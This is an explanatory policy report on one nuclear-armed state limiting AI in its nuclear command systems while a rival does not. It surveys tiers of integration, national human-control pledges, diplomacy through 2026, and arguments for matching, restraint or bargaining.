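# When one nuclear-armed state limits AI in its nuclear forces and its rival does not

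## What AI does in nuclear forces, and when restraint becomes one-sided

Nuclear-armed states have relied on computers for decades to watch for attack and carry orders to their forces, and they are now deciding how much of that work to give to artificial intelligence (AI). Two rivals, State A and State B, may decide differently. State A bars AI from the systems that warn of a missile attack and from those that help its leader choose a response. Its officers read radar and satellite data with conventional software, telephone other stations to check what they see, and draw up the response options themselves. State B installs a machine-learning model that merges the same kinds of data, estimates the likelihood that an attack is under way, and gives its leader a ranked list of responses. In both states, a person gives the final order. State A is the restrained state, State B is the integrating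 state, and their situation is called asymmetric adoption.

The public record contains partial asymmetries, in which one state holds back on AI in some part of its force where another appears to be going ahead. It contains no proven case as clear-cut as that of A and B, in large part because of secrecy. Lin (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that the public does not know how any given state uses AI for any given purpose in nuclear command.

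### The authority and the machinery

These systems make up a state's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3): the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which leaders learn of an attack, decide, and send orders to nuclear forces. In a workshop background paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson put the American total at more than 250 separate programs, sensors and sets of equipment. They describe the mission of NC3 as "always/never", meaning that nuclear weapons should work whenever the President orders their use, and never without such an order.

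Nuclear command and control (NC2) differs from NC3, though writers often confuse the two. Shanahan (2025), a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, treats NC2 as the exercise of the President's authority over nuclear operations and NC3 as the means of exercising it in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*. In the United States, the President alone holds that authority. *Nuclear Operations* (2020), a U.S. Air Force doctrine manual, states that any use of a nuclear weapon requires an explicit presidential order and that the decision is always political rather than military.

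The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)* (2014) lists five functions that NC3 systems make possible. Situation monitoring means watching forces, possible targets and world events. Planning means preparing options for nuclear use, and decision-making covers the assessment and consultation that lead to a choice among them. Force management covers the training, deployment and upkeep of weapons and crews, and force direction means sending orders to fire or to stop.

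A promise that a human will always decide on nuclear use applies to nuclear command and control (NC2). It leaves open how much of nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3) a state may automate, and most proposals for AI concern NC3.

### Old automation and new AI

A ban on "AI" can mean several things, because nuclear operations have used automation and AI of some kind for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025). The older programs follow rules that people wrote, mostly "if this, then that". Machine-learning systems instead adjust a vast set of internal numbers to fit training data. Lin stresses that people generally cannot tell from those numbers why a system produced a particular output. Generative AI, the kind behind ChatGPT, is machine learning that produces new text, images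 or sound.

This difference helps explain a conflict in the sources. Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intends to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop, held in February of the same year, accepted that AI is already at work in parts of both, mainly in early warning and signals processing. The conflict is probably in part a matter of definition. According to the workshop report, the United States uses "classic", rule-based AI to merge data from several command centres for tactical early warning. The report adds that the United States is likely exploring machine learning for this work, and that any use of generative AI is unclear. Definitions may not explain the whole conflict, since the report also refers to years of military use of narrow AI tools for signals intelligence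 and early warning, some of it within the NC3 process.

It makes sense for one-sided restraint to cover only machine learning. A state that barred every rule-based program would have to dismantle warning systems it has run for a generation, which nobody is proposing.

### Four tiers of integration

AI can enter a nuclear force at four tiers, which run from work far removed from any launch to the launch itself.

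The lowest tier is support work. The standard example is predictive maintenance, in which a model estimates when a part in a missile or aircraft is about to fail so that a crew can replace it first. Mistakes do little harm, and staff have time to check the output and soon learn whether the prediction was right. Workshop participants at the Federation of American Scientists agreed that AI in maintenance carried little risk and could make weapons safer. Lin gives an even more minor example of AI in nuclear command that worries no one, the auto-complete feature in the word processors nuclear staffs use to write reports.

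The next tier is warning and intelligence. A typical system would merge data from radar, satellites and other sensors and judge whether missiles are coming. Specialists differ on how dangerous this is. CSIS's *Left of Launch* groups intelligence and warning with logistics and maintenance as uses that come well before any launch decision. The workshop participants also considered early warning a lower-stakes use if older rule-based programs merged the data, but they were more wary of generative AI.

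A state's nuclear forces determine how closely launch is tied to warning. Under launch on warning, a state fires when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. A state adopts this posture to avoid losing vulnerable missiles, such as those in fixed silos, but it may leave the leader only minutes to decide. The warning system's output is then nearly all the evidence the leader has, and if the report is false, the state starts a nuclear war by mistake. A state that keeps its weapons on hidden submarines can wait for confirmation, so the same AI model in its warning centre matters much less. Lin therefore argues that nobody can judge AI in nuclear command apart from the forces it serves.

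Decision support is the tier above warning. Here the AI works on the choice itself, for example by proposing courses of action to a commander and ranking them. Software that reassigns weapons to new targets as a crisis unfolds also belongs here, although *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) treats such adaptive targeting as a separate subsystem. The AI's output is harder to check at this tier. A maintenance forecast can be checked against whether the part fails, but there may be no way to check an estimate of an enemy leader's intentions until it is too late.

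Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, also does the most harm in decision support. Time pressure and high stakes make it worse, and a nuclear crisis has both. Small design choices can increase it too. In the workshop papers, Wolfsthal contrasts a green box on a screen reading "missile fueling identified" with a flashing red one reading "missile launch preparation detected", though both could describe the same observation. Shanahan adds that the opposite habit, dismissing a machine's finding in favour of gut instinct, could be just as calamitous.

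The highest tier is launch execution. A program would belong here if it issued the launch order on its own after sensors reported an attack and contact with the leadership failed. The usual comparison is the Soviet Perimeter system. A tool that only keeps a radio link open through jamming is better classed as support work, even though it helps deliver the same order. Lin wrote that there is no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch, but Wolfsthal and Stephenson cite analysts who favour delegating nuclear decisions to automated systems.

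Most of the current debate concerns the middle of this range. In the United States, AI's role is likely to grow first in early-warning sensors and decision-support tools, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*.

### How two states can both keep a human in the loop

A state can set its limit at any of these tiers. It might forbid only automatic launch, forbid decision support as well, or allow machine learning only in maintenance. All of these are forms of restraint, so saying that a state "limits AI in its nuclear forces" does not specify which one it has chosen.

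"Human in the loop", the phrase governments most often use, does not distinguish them either. It means that a person must take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons, but states differ on how much it covers. The United States applies it to "all actions critical to informing and executing" a presidential decision, while Britain promises "human political control". Lin shows how little such wording may require by imagining a chain with no people in it, which begins with raw satellite and radar data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to the national leader. The leader then decides, so a human is in the loop, but the leader knows nothing about the situation except what the machine has supplied.

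State A and State B could both sign and honour the same declaration on human control. Their asymmetry would lie entirely in warning and decision support, which the declaration need not cover. Some officials use an even looser formula. U.S. Air Force and Space Force officers quoted in TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America's Nuclear Arsenal* want people "in or at least on the loop", and a person on the loop usually supervises a process that continues unless someone intervenes.

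Restraint also has to be a choice. The workshop participants at the Federation of American Scientists noted that much of the American NC3 system is too old to run modern AI in operations. A state in that position may look restrained when it is only waiting for new equipment. A state could also lose its restraint without anyone deciding to give it up. Wolfsthal and Stephenson expect that AI may blend into core NC3 systems by default as ordinary computing comes to depend on it for basic functions.

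One state need not be the restrained one at every tier. A might bar AI from decision support but allow it in warning, while B does the opposite. Which state is restrained would then depend on the tier.

### AI outside the nuclear command system

Everything so far concerns AI inside a state's own nuclear command system. A separate danger is that a rival's conventional forces may use AI to find or attack nuclear weapons. Discussions of restraint often don't distinguish between the two.

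Second-strike capability is at stake. This is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after suffering a nuclear attack, and it depends largely on weapons that an attacker cannot find, such as missiles on submarines at sea or on trucks that keep moving. A state with this capability can deter an attack without firing first.

Counterforce, meaning an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons and command system rather than its cities, threatens that ability. Such an attack need not be nuclear. Wolfsthal describes the Russian and Chinese fear of a "splendid strike", in which the United States would destroy much of an opponent's arsenal with conventional weapons and use missile defences to limit the retaliation. Mobile missiles have been a main obstacle to such a strike. AI would weaken that obstacle if it could pick launchers out of satellite images, or track submarines by combining underwater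 drones with models of the ocean. Whether it can do so in practice is a separate question.

None of this equipment has to be part of NC3. Even if State B accepted every limit that State A observes in warning, decision support and launch, it could still build an AI system that tracks A's submarines, and A's restraint inside its own command system would not protect against that.

State A also would not solve the problem by dropping its ban and installing the same warning and decision-support models that B uses in NC3, because A's submarines would be no quieter and its launchers no harder to see. Faster warning might let A launch its silo-based missiles before incoming warheads arrived, but this is launch on warning, which carries the risk of a false alarm. Faster warning also would not help a submarine whose pursuer is already close.

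The two kinds of AI are not always separate. Lin describes an AI authorized to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve nuclear forces, the side that loses them may conclude that its nuclear command is under attack. AI used outside NC3 can also influence a restrained state's own nuclear decisions. Shanahan worries that analysts will prepare intelligence assessments with language models and pass them into nuclear planning, where leaders may not know that AI was involved. He wants any such use explicitly disclosed. A ban that applied only to formal NC3 systems would not cover it.

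Both kinds of AI can affect strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first. Shanahan uses a wider definition from the physicist James Acton, which requires that neither side have, or believe it has, a reason to change its force posture out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons in a crisis. Under this definition, a state can upset stability by moving its weapons or building more of them, well before anyone considers using them.

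A state can do this without hostile intent. In the security dilemma, steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, and the other responds. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the standard account, Jervis (1978) argued that the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack, and nearly disappears when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. He classed attack-warning systems as defensive. By that test, AI that only improved State B's warning should not alarm State A. But software that recognises military hardware in satellite images can serve a warning centre or a targeting staff, and A cannot easily tell which is using it.

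Jervis also held that a state can keep its second-strike capability despite wide variations in the other side's forces, so it has no purely military reason to answer every increase in arms with one of its own. State A can apply that reasoning to AI and choose not to match B's new warning and decision-support systems, as long as A's submarines and mobile launchers stay hidden. If B learns to find them, the reasoning no longer holds, regardless of what A has decided about AI in its own command system.

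## Which nuclear-armed states have accepted limits, and which are proceeding

Six nuclear-armed states have said publicly that humans will keep control over the use of nuclear weapons: the United States, Britain, France, China, Russia and India. None of their statements bars the use of AI in early warning or decision support. The statements differ on how much of the work before a launch order must involve a person. The governments have published far less about the systems they are building than about their promises.

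### The American commitment

The American promise grew out of the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google head Eric Schmidt. In 2021 the commission called for restrictions on AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that Defense Department officials found the idea odd when he raised it that year. He said it got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's main statement of nuclear policy, almost because those officials had bigger problems to deal with.

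In its October 2022 review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." on beginning or ending nuclear use, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. The word "executing" rules out a machine that launches by itself. "Informing" extends the promise to warning and decision support, because a radar report or a list of options informs the President's choice. A person must take part in those tiers, but a model could still merge the sensor data as long as an officer had some role before the result reached the President. Maintenance software falls outside the promise, since a repair forecast is hardly critical to a decision on nuclear use.

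McGuire takes a similarly permissive view. He called the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong and expects AI to be a great help in early warning. He would reserve for the President only the opening decision to use nuclear weapons. Once nuclear weapons are flying, he expects leaders to delegate, and AI probably to make many of the choices. In the same conversation, Pranay Vaddi, who directed arms control policy on Biden's National Security Council, described a related case in which a President approves one attack option and autonomous weapons already in the region then strike their targets without further approval. Vaddi said no American nuclear delivery system works this way, though he could imagine policymakers seeing the benefits in thirty years. The word "executing" seems to require a person in each such strike, but one could also read it as requiring only the first approval.

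Congress adopted a narrower version in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2025. The act made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. That principle covers how the President's order is carried out, but not the information on which the President bases it. Because the provision is law, it stays in force under a new President unless Congress changes it.

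After the Trump administration returned, it was less clear whether the 2022 promise still stood. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* reported that Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told senators on 3 March 2026 that he planned no formal Nuclear Posture Review and thought the declaratory policy of Trump's first term was "very good". The first-term review dates from 2018, four years before the promise on AI.

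The administration removed most of the doubt that spring in its national report to the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), a speech, quotes the report's pledge that a human will stay in the loop, without exception, when officials are "informing and executing the President's decisions" on starting or ending nuclear use. Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for nuclear limits.

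The wording adopted after the change of administration therefore keeps "informing" but drops "all actions critical to". A strict reader could argue that the old wording required a person at every critical step and that the new wording requires one only somewhere in the process. The change may also be only editorial. The Pentagon has since begun revising its guidance on nuclear employment, but the changes the Arms Control Association (2026) reported in August concern tactical weapons and limited attack options.

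### What the other states have promised

Britain and France accepted a limit as broad as the American one. In a 2022 joint working paper, the three governments promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear employment. Britain's separate formula, "human political control", could require less, since it is arguably satisfied as long as the prime minister gives the final order. The British and French commitments do not depend on who governs in Washington.

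In 2023, according to Kimball, the State Department put the same language into its first draft of a political declaration on military AI, but the published version left it out. A 2024 summit in South Korea on responsible military AI produced a "Blueprint for Action" that included the language, and the United States endorsed the blueprint. Kimball considers American, Russian and Chinese support for that series of summits inadequate.

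China's commitment is much narrower. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". This does not cover how the decision is informed or carried out, so the fully automated chain that Lin imagined, with a leader choosing at the end, would satisfy it. The two leaders also spoke of developing military AI prudently and responsibly, but that sets no limit on any tier.

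Vaddi considered it a success to get the same sentence into both governments' accounts of the meeting, but he would not call it an agreement. The Trump administration's own pledge covers everything in the sentence and more. Shen Jian, China's ambassador for disarmament, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that weapons should remain under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, a Reuters report. Both governments therefore still support the substance of the sentence, although Trump and Xi left it out of their joint declaration in November 2026.

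In its own report to the 2026 NPT conference, Russia stated that human involvement and judgment "play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", in Kimball's translation, and that this remains constant as technology advances. The analyst behind the newsletter *Messages from Moscow*, who examined the Russian paper, knew of no earlier Russian commitment like it. The commitment's scope is hard to determine. "The field of nuclear weapons" could cover all four tiers, but people could still play a "decisive" role if machines did everything except approve the launch.

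Manish Tewari, a member of India's parliament, told a UN disarmament committee on 19 October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Like the Biden-Xi sentence, this covers only that decision. Tewari acknowledged that AI in nuclear command raises "real questions" but named no use that India would give up.

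None of this amounts to a treaty. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments readily disavow algorithms that would launch nuclear weapons on their own, but have not formally committed to renouncing them. Kimball adds that governments have not agreed on definitions.

### What the states are doing

Most of the public evidence on integrating AI into nuclear forces comes from the United States, largely because its commanders testify to Congress. In October 2024 the head of U.S. Strategic Command (USSTRATCOM), which runs the country's nuclear forces, said that advanced AI gave "decision advantage" and strengthened deterrence. His successor, Richard Correll, went further in March 2026, telling a House subcommittee that AI and machine learning were "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission" because they help analyse vast streams of data.

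Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, who study military AI, give a different impression. They told the magazine War on the Rocks that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work (Scharre and Depp, 2026). They acknowledged that some nuclear work continued, such as using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack.

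The two accounts are compatible if Correll was describing how his headquarters handles information. His sentence is not evidence that machine learning is used in the warning system or in preparing a President's options. It does show that the United States has extended its use of machine learning beyond maintenance and cybersecurity to analysis at the command responsible for nuclear war. That analysis could count as support work or as intelligence, depending on the data the software reads, which he did not specify. The older, rule-based programs in American tactical early warning, which the Federation of American Scientists workshop described, are separate from this use of machine learning.

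Evidence about China is thinner. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute wrote in February 2026 that both China and the United States showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems, according to The Straits Times. "Nuclear-related" systems can include conventional forces. In September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and cited AI-directed strikes in the war with Iran. His comments are evidence of official interest in military AI generally, but not of how China's warning centres operate.

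There is even less evidence on Russia. In the editorial *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) asserts that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are all "racing to integrate AI tools" into conventional systems and nuclear command, but he offers no evidence there for the claims about Russia and China. Russia inherited the Soviet Perimeter system, but its design is decades old and does not show what Russia is doing with machine learning today.

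In the same editorial, Kimball warns that autonomous weapons with AI targeting could be used against nuclear infrastructure, and writes that India "launched such an attack" during its 2025 war with Pakistan. He does not identify the weapon or the target. Perry World House describes the Indian action as airstrikes deep inside Pakistani territory. Even if Kimball is right, the case concerns conventional weapons, not AI within India's nuclear command.

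The table lists each state's promise alongside what outsiders have reported about its practice. Each has its own confidence rating, because a promise can be well documented even when there is almost no evidence of the state's conduct.

| State | Stated limit | Known or reported integration | Source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for informing and executing presidential decisions | Data analysis at Strategic Command; AI in NC3 cybersecurity; rule-based programs in early warning | Kimball; Scharre and Depp; Federation of American Scientists | High on the promise; moderate on practice |
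| Britain | Human control over actions critical to informing and executing decisions; "human political control" | No specific nuclear use established | Kimball | High on the promise; very low on practice |
| France | The same joint wording as Britain and the United States | No specific nuclear use established | Kimball | High on the promise; very low on practice |
| China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Signs of deeper integration in nuclear and nuclear-related systems; tier unclear | The Straits Times, citing Saalman | High on the promise; low on practice |
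| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play a "decisive role" | Alleged integration in nuclear command; uncrewed Poseidon torpedo | Kimball; ChinaTalk | Moderate on the promise, whose scope is vague; low on AI in command |
| India | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons | No specific use in nuclear command established | News India Times | Moderate on the promise; very low on practice |
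| Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | Not established | Not established | None | Very low |

### The crewed bomber and the uncrewed torpedo

One difference between the United States and Russia is in their weapons rather than their command systems. The U.S. Air Force designed its new stealth bomber, the B-21, to be able to fly without a crew, but has said it will have a crew on nuclear missions. Russia has developed Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo meant to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. McGuire said American officials have long worried that Poseidon poses an arms-control problem and a technical risk of accidental use and escalation.

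An uncrewed torpedo crossing an ocean could travel for days and must navigate on the way, so its software may face situations that nobody foresaw. Ballistic missiles also have no crew, but they reach their targets in about half an hour along a path that people chose before launch. A bomber has a crew that can notice when something has gone wrong, and commanders can recall it.

The contrast shows that the United States kept people aboard a nuclear weapon system when it had an alternative, and that Russia chose an uncrewed one. It is weaker evidence about AI, because conventional guidance software could steer Poseidon for much of its journey, and how much machine learning it uses, if any, is not public. An uncrewed weapon also does not imply an automatic launch order. A Russian president could personally order every Poseidon launch and remain within the letter of Russia's 2026 statement.

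### Diplomacy from December 2025 to November 2026

On 1 December 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 80/23 on AI in nuclear command. In the text Kimball quotes, it urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that command systems with AI in them will stay "subject to human control and oversight" and will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

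Pravda.Ru's *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI* reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the UN text, and attributes their refusal to vague language that could restrict military development. Pravda.Ru is a weak source on a UN vote, and not supporting the text could mean either voting against it or abstaining. If the report is right, these states declined to back a text whose ban on machine-initiated decisions resembles what six of them have promised on their own. The more likely obstacles were its reach over the whole command system and its request that states publish how they apply the principle.

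The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations in Geneva later that month (TRT World, *US holds high-level nuclear talks with Russia and China in Geneva*), but no successor treaty followed. New START never regulated AI, but its expiry leaves fewer standing arrangements to which a limit on AI could be attached. According to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*, the United States and Russia still carry out several Cold War measures for reducing nuclear risk, while the United States and China have barely any. The United States therefore has fewer ways to follow up on its joint sentence on human control with China than it would have with Russia.

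The NPT review conference ended in May without an agreed outcome, for the third time in a row. In July, Nobel laureates, religious leaders, nuclear specialists and staff from AI companies met at the Vatican, according to the Arms Control Association's August 2026 newsletter, *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations*. In the Rome Declaration of 16 July, they warned of "an equally dangerous AI race" alongside the nuclear one, as quoted in the Association's *Mitigating the Risks of AI in Nuclear Operations*, and called on governments and AI developers to act. The declaration did not commit any state to anything.

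In September, before Trump and Xi met in Washington, two scholars in a long-running dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University proposed limits on AI around nuclear command. One of them, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the United States and China could not use the same words to justify different degrees of automation. The Straits Times reported that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals.

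The two governments announced an official AI dialogue that month. It has not produced any publicly known joint limit on AI in nuclear command. After the leaders met again in November, Trump said he and Xi agreed that guardrails for AI were good, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In that remark, he did not specify which systems the guardrails would cover.

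The five NPT-recognised nuclear-weapon states, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, held a separate consultation in New York in the week of 5 October. Diplomats speaking anonymously to the magazine *Arms Control Today* described it as an effort to understand one another's doctrines and postures. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), none of the five governments had disclosed what was discussed. France, which chairs the group, had earlier proposed an agenda of strategic risk reduction, fissile material, nuclear testing and strategic stability. Pravda.Ru includes AI among the subjects of these consultations, but the French agenda does not. AI could have come up under risk reduction, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

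The year's most prominent meeting followed on 19 November, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. Pravda.Ru, relaying the *South China Morning Post*, reported that the three countries were seeking an agreement there on human control over nuclear use. Xinhua's text of the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) does not mention AI. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no date. A three-way promise on human control would have required little new concession, since each government had already made one separately.

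### Which asymmetries the record supports

Two one-sided differences are well documented, one in promises and the other in delivery systems. The United States, Britain and France have promised a human role in informing a nuclear decision, while China has promised one only in the decision itself. The United States has chosen to put crews on its nuclear bombers, while Russia has built an uncrewed nuclear torpedo. Neither difference shows that one state keeps AI out of its warning or decision-support systems while a rival builds it in.

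The allegations about those middle tiers mostly describe rivals moving in the same direction, perhaps at different speeds, rather than asymmetric adoption. Saalman sees signs of integration in both China and the United States, and Kimball describes a race among three militaries. A claim that China or Russia is pressing ahead while the United States holds back would need evidence of American abstention, and Correll's testimony suggests the opposite. There is also little evidence beyond the other states' silence that they are restrained while the United States integrates AI.

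It is not possible to tell from open sources whether any country now relies on machine learning for operational nuclear warning, or to rank a leader's options, while its rival has decided not to. The missing facts include what software Chinese and Russian command centres use, what data US Strategic Command's models take as input, and the reasons for any difference between rivals.

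## Three views of what the restrained state should do

A government that keeps AI out of part of its nuclear force usually has to set its policy without knowing how much its rival uses AI in its own. It has three broad choices. It can match the rival by building AI into that part too, keep its limits whatever the rival does, or bargain by keeping them only if the rival accepts the same ones.

All three views have defenders, but few of them wrote specifically about one state limiting AI in its nuclear forces while its rival does not. Some wrote about military AI in general. Most are Americans advising the United States, and several hold parts of more than one view.

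### Match the rival

The most far-reaching form of matching is an automated launch system. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States may need one because new weapons leave its leaders too little time to respond to an attack. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to arrive. Land-based missiles cut that to about 30 minutes and submarine-launched missiles to about 15, and an engineer they quote estimates that a hypersonic cruise missile would take perhaps six. Stealthy cruise missiles could also knock out parts of the NC3 system at the start of an attack. The argument makes little use of AI in Russian or Chinese nuclear command and would hold even if neither country had any.

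Lowther and McGiffin saw serious drawbacks in three options for the United States and offered AI as a fourth. The United States could put its land-based missiles on roads and railways so that enough of them would survive a surprise attack. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles near its rivals, leaving them as little time to respond as it has, in the hope that they would negotiate.

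"Dead hand" is the Western nickname for the Soviet system Perimeter. As they describe it, once activated, it treats a loss of contact with the leadership as a sign that an attack has killed the leaders, and then launches missiles that transmit firing codes to the rest of the force. The American system would also assess the incoming attack and choose the response itself, from a set the president had approved beforehand.

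They described the design in more detail about five years later, in War on the Rocks' *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*. After an election, the new president would review a range of first-strike scenarios with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would have two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster and, during an attack, show the president the option closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest scenario and authorize the response without further human approval. A president in a crisis could switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary.

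To guard against error, several algorithms, each built differently, would have to agree before the system passed on their assessment, and a person would step in if they disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin oppose any use of general AI and maintain that their system avoids giving AI decision-making authority, since the president has already made the choices. That claim is hard to reconcile with automatic mode, because software has to determine that an attack is real and which scenario it resembles before the president's choice can take effect.

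Most people who want more AI in nuclear forces would not give it authority to launch. Peters (2026), of the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* that American planners should use AI to estimate how an adversary would react. In his example, planners ask what China would do if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan island with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat the forecast as one input among others. Peters quotes Shanahan's warnings about launch with approval and holds that humans should never give a machine authority over courses of action or targets.

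Even the sharpest critic of the dead hand belongs partly to this larger group. In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to Lowther and McGiffin, O'Brien (2019) expects AI to be essential in intelligence work and gives the example of a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk. In 1962 American intelligence photographed the ship loading at a northern naval base known for storing nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963. In the meantime, American military leaders had planned to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing that warheads were probably there. Software that sorted such material could have made the connection in time.

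A state might still prefer to wait for an agreement that also binds its rival. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence research group, argue that no such agreement can work. Arms control relies on what they call count-and-cap logic, in which a treaty limits the number of weapons and each side counts the other's. They regard AI as a general-purpose capability, more like an industrial base than a class of weapon. The same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign, and an inspector would see no change in inventory. They also expect the United States to obey any treaty and China to cheat. They propose instead that the United States deny China advanced chips and other inputs while moving as fast as it can. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model,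 wrote most of the section containing the count-and-cap argument and that they edited it.

Combined, these arguments make the following case:

1. Deterrence depends on the rival's belief that the state will detect an attack, choose a response and get the order out in time.
2. New weapons are shrinking the time for all of this.
3. AI can do part of the work faster than people can, and may predict the rival's behaviour better.
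4. No agreement will keep the rival from using AI in this way, because nobody can count or inspect it.
5. A state that holds back will therefore decide more slowly and on poorer information than its rival, and will get nothing in return.

Supporters of automated launch add that some attacks will leave even a well-advised president too little time to decide, so the president must choose a response in advance and let software carry it out.

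The weakest part of the case for automated launch is its claim that new Russian weapons shorten the time a president has to decide. O'Brien reviewed these weapons and found that most do little to shorten it. Avangard, a glider launched on a ballistic missile, is slower over a long route than an ordinary missile, so it gives more warning. The Poseidon torpedo can threaten ports but cannot reach a command post in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near the coast are a real danger to Washington, but they already were during the Cold War. O'Brien's list omits the six-minute hypersonic cruise missile, which Lowther and McGiffin described as still in development. Even if that weapon does shorten the decision time, US missile submarines at sea could still retaliate after Washington was destroyed.

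The safeguard is also a problem because it requires a person to step in when the algorithms disagree, while the system is meant for attacks that leave no person time to act. Lowther and McGiffin were tentative in 2019, writing that AI was no panacea, that it might ease the time problem only slightly, and that whether the United States built the system was not their primary concern.

None of this applies to the larger group, whose argument depends on AI doing the work better. Peters says that if models can predict an adversary's behaviour better than people can, "it's irresponsible not to use them". He gives no evidence that they can, and there have been too few nuclear crises to show whether a forecast of 2 percent should have been 10. Dodge and Hochberg do not provide this evidence either, because they write about AI arms control in general. A government could accept everything they say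 about treaties and still decide to keep AI out of its own warning centres.

### Restrain alone

That conclusion makes sense if the limits protect the state that adopts them. Shanahan offers the strongest support for it, writing that there may be no better case for the precautionary principle than AI in nuclear operations. Under that principle, a government should act to prevent a possible catastrophe without waiting for proof of danger.

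Shanahan's main concern is that nobody can test the whole system. The U.S. Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and a far larger number of conventional networks and sensors feed into them or could. No model or simulation can reproduce how all of these would behave in a real crisis, and he considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient. A government could test each AI tool separately, find that it works, and still not know how the tools would behave together.

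He fears above all that errors will cascade. Suppose one model analyzes satellite images and misclassifies a routine missile exercise as preparations to launch. A second model, which merges intelligence reports, then raises its estimate of the chance of an attack based on that finding. A third ranks retaliation higher on the list of options. The leader sees three results that appear to confirm one another, although all three rest on the same mistake. The same problem could defeat the safeguard in the dead hand proposal, which depends on the algorithms failing in different ways.

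Shanahan also worries about AI agents, programs that pursue a task across several systems with little or no human direction. He expects that enforcing limits on what agents do will be far harder than directing them to a particular task. An adversary could exploit all of these weaknesses, for instance by faking a recording of a political leader or planting false warning signs.

These are mostly dangers to the state that installs the AI. A faulty warning model in State A would mislead A's leader whether or not State B had a model of its own. If A copied B's system, it would take on the same kinds of error.

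Restraint also benefits the rival. If State A launches on a false alarm, its missiles land on State B, and B's retaliation lands on A. Anything that makes a false alarm less likely protects both states, even if B promises nothing in return. A government that accepts this reasoning can limit AI in its own forces without waiting for talks to succeed.

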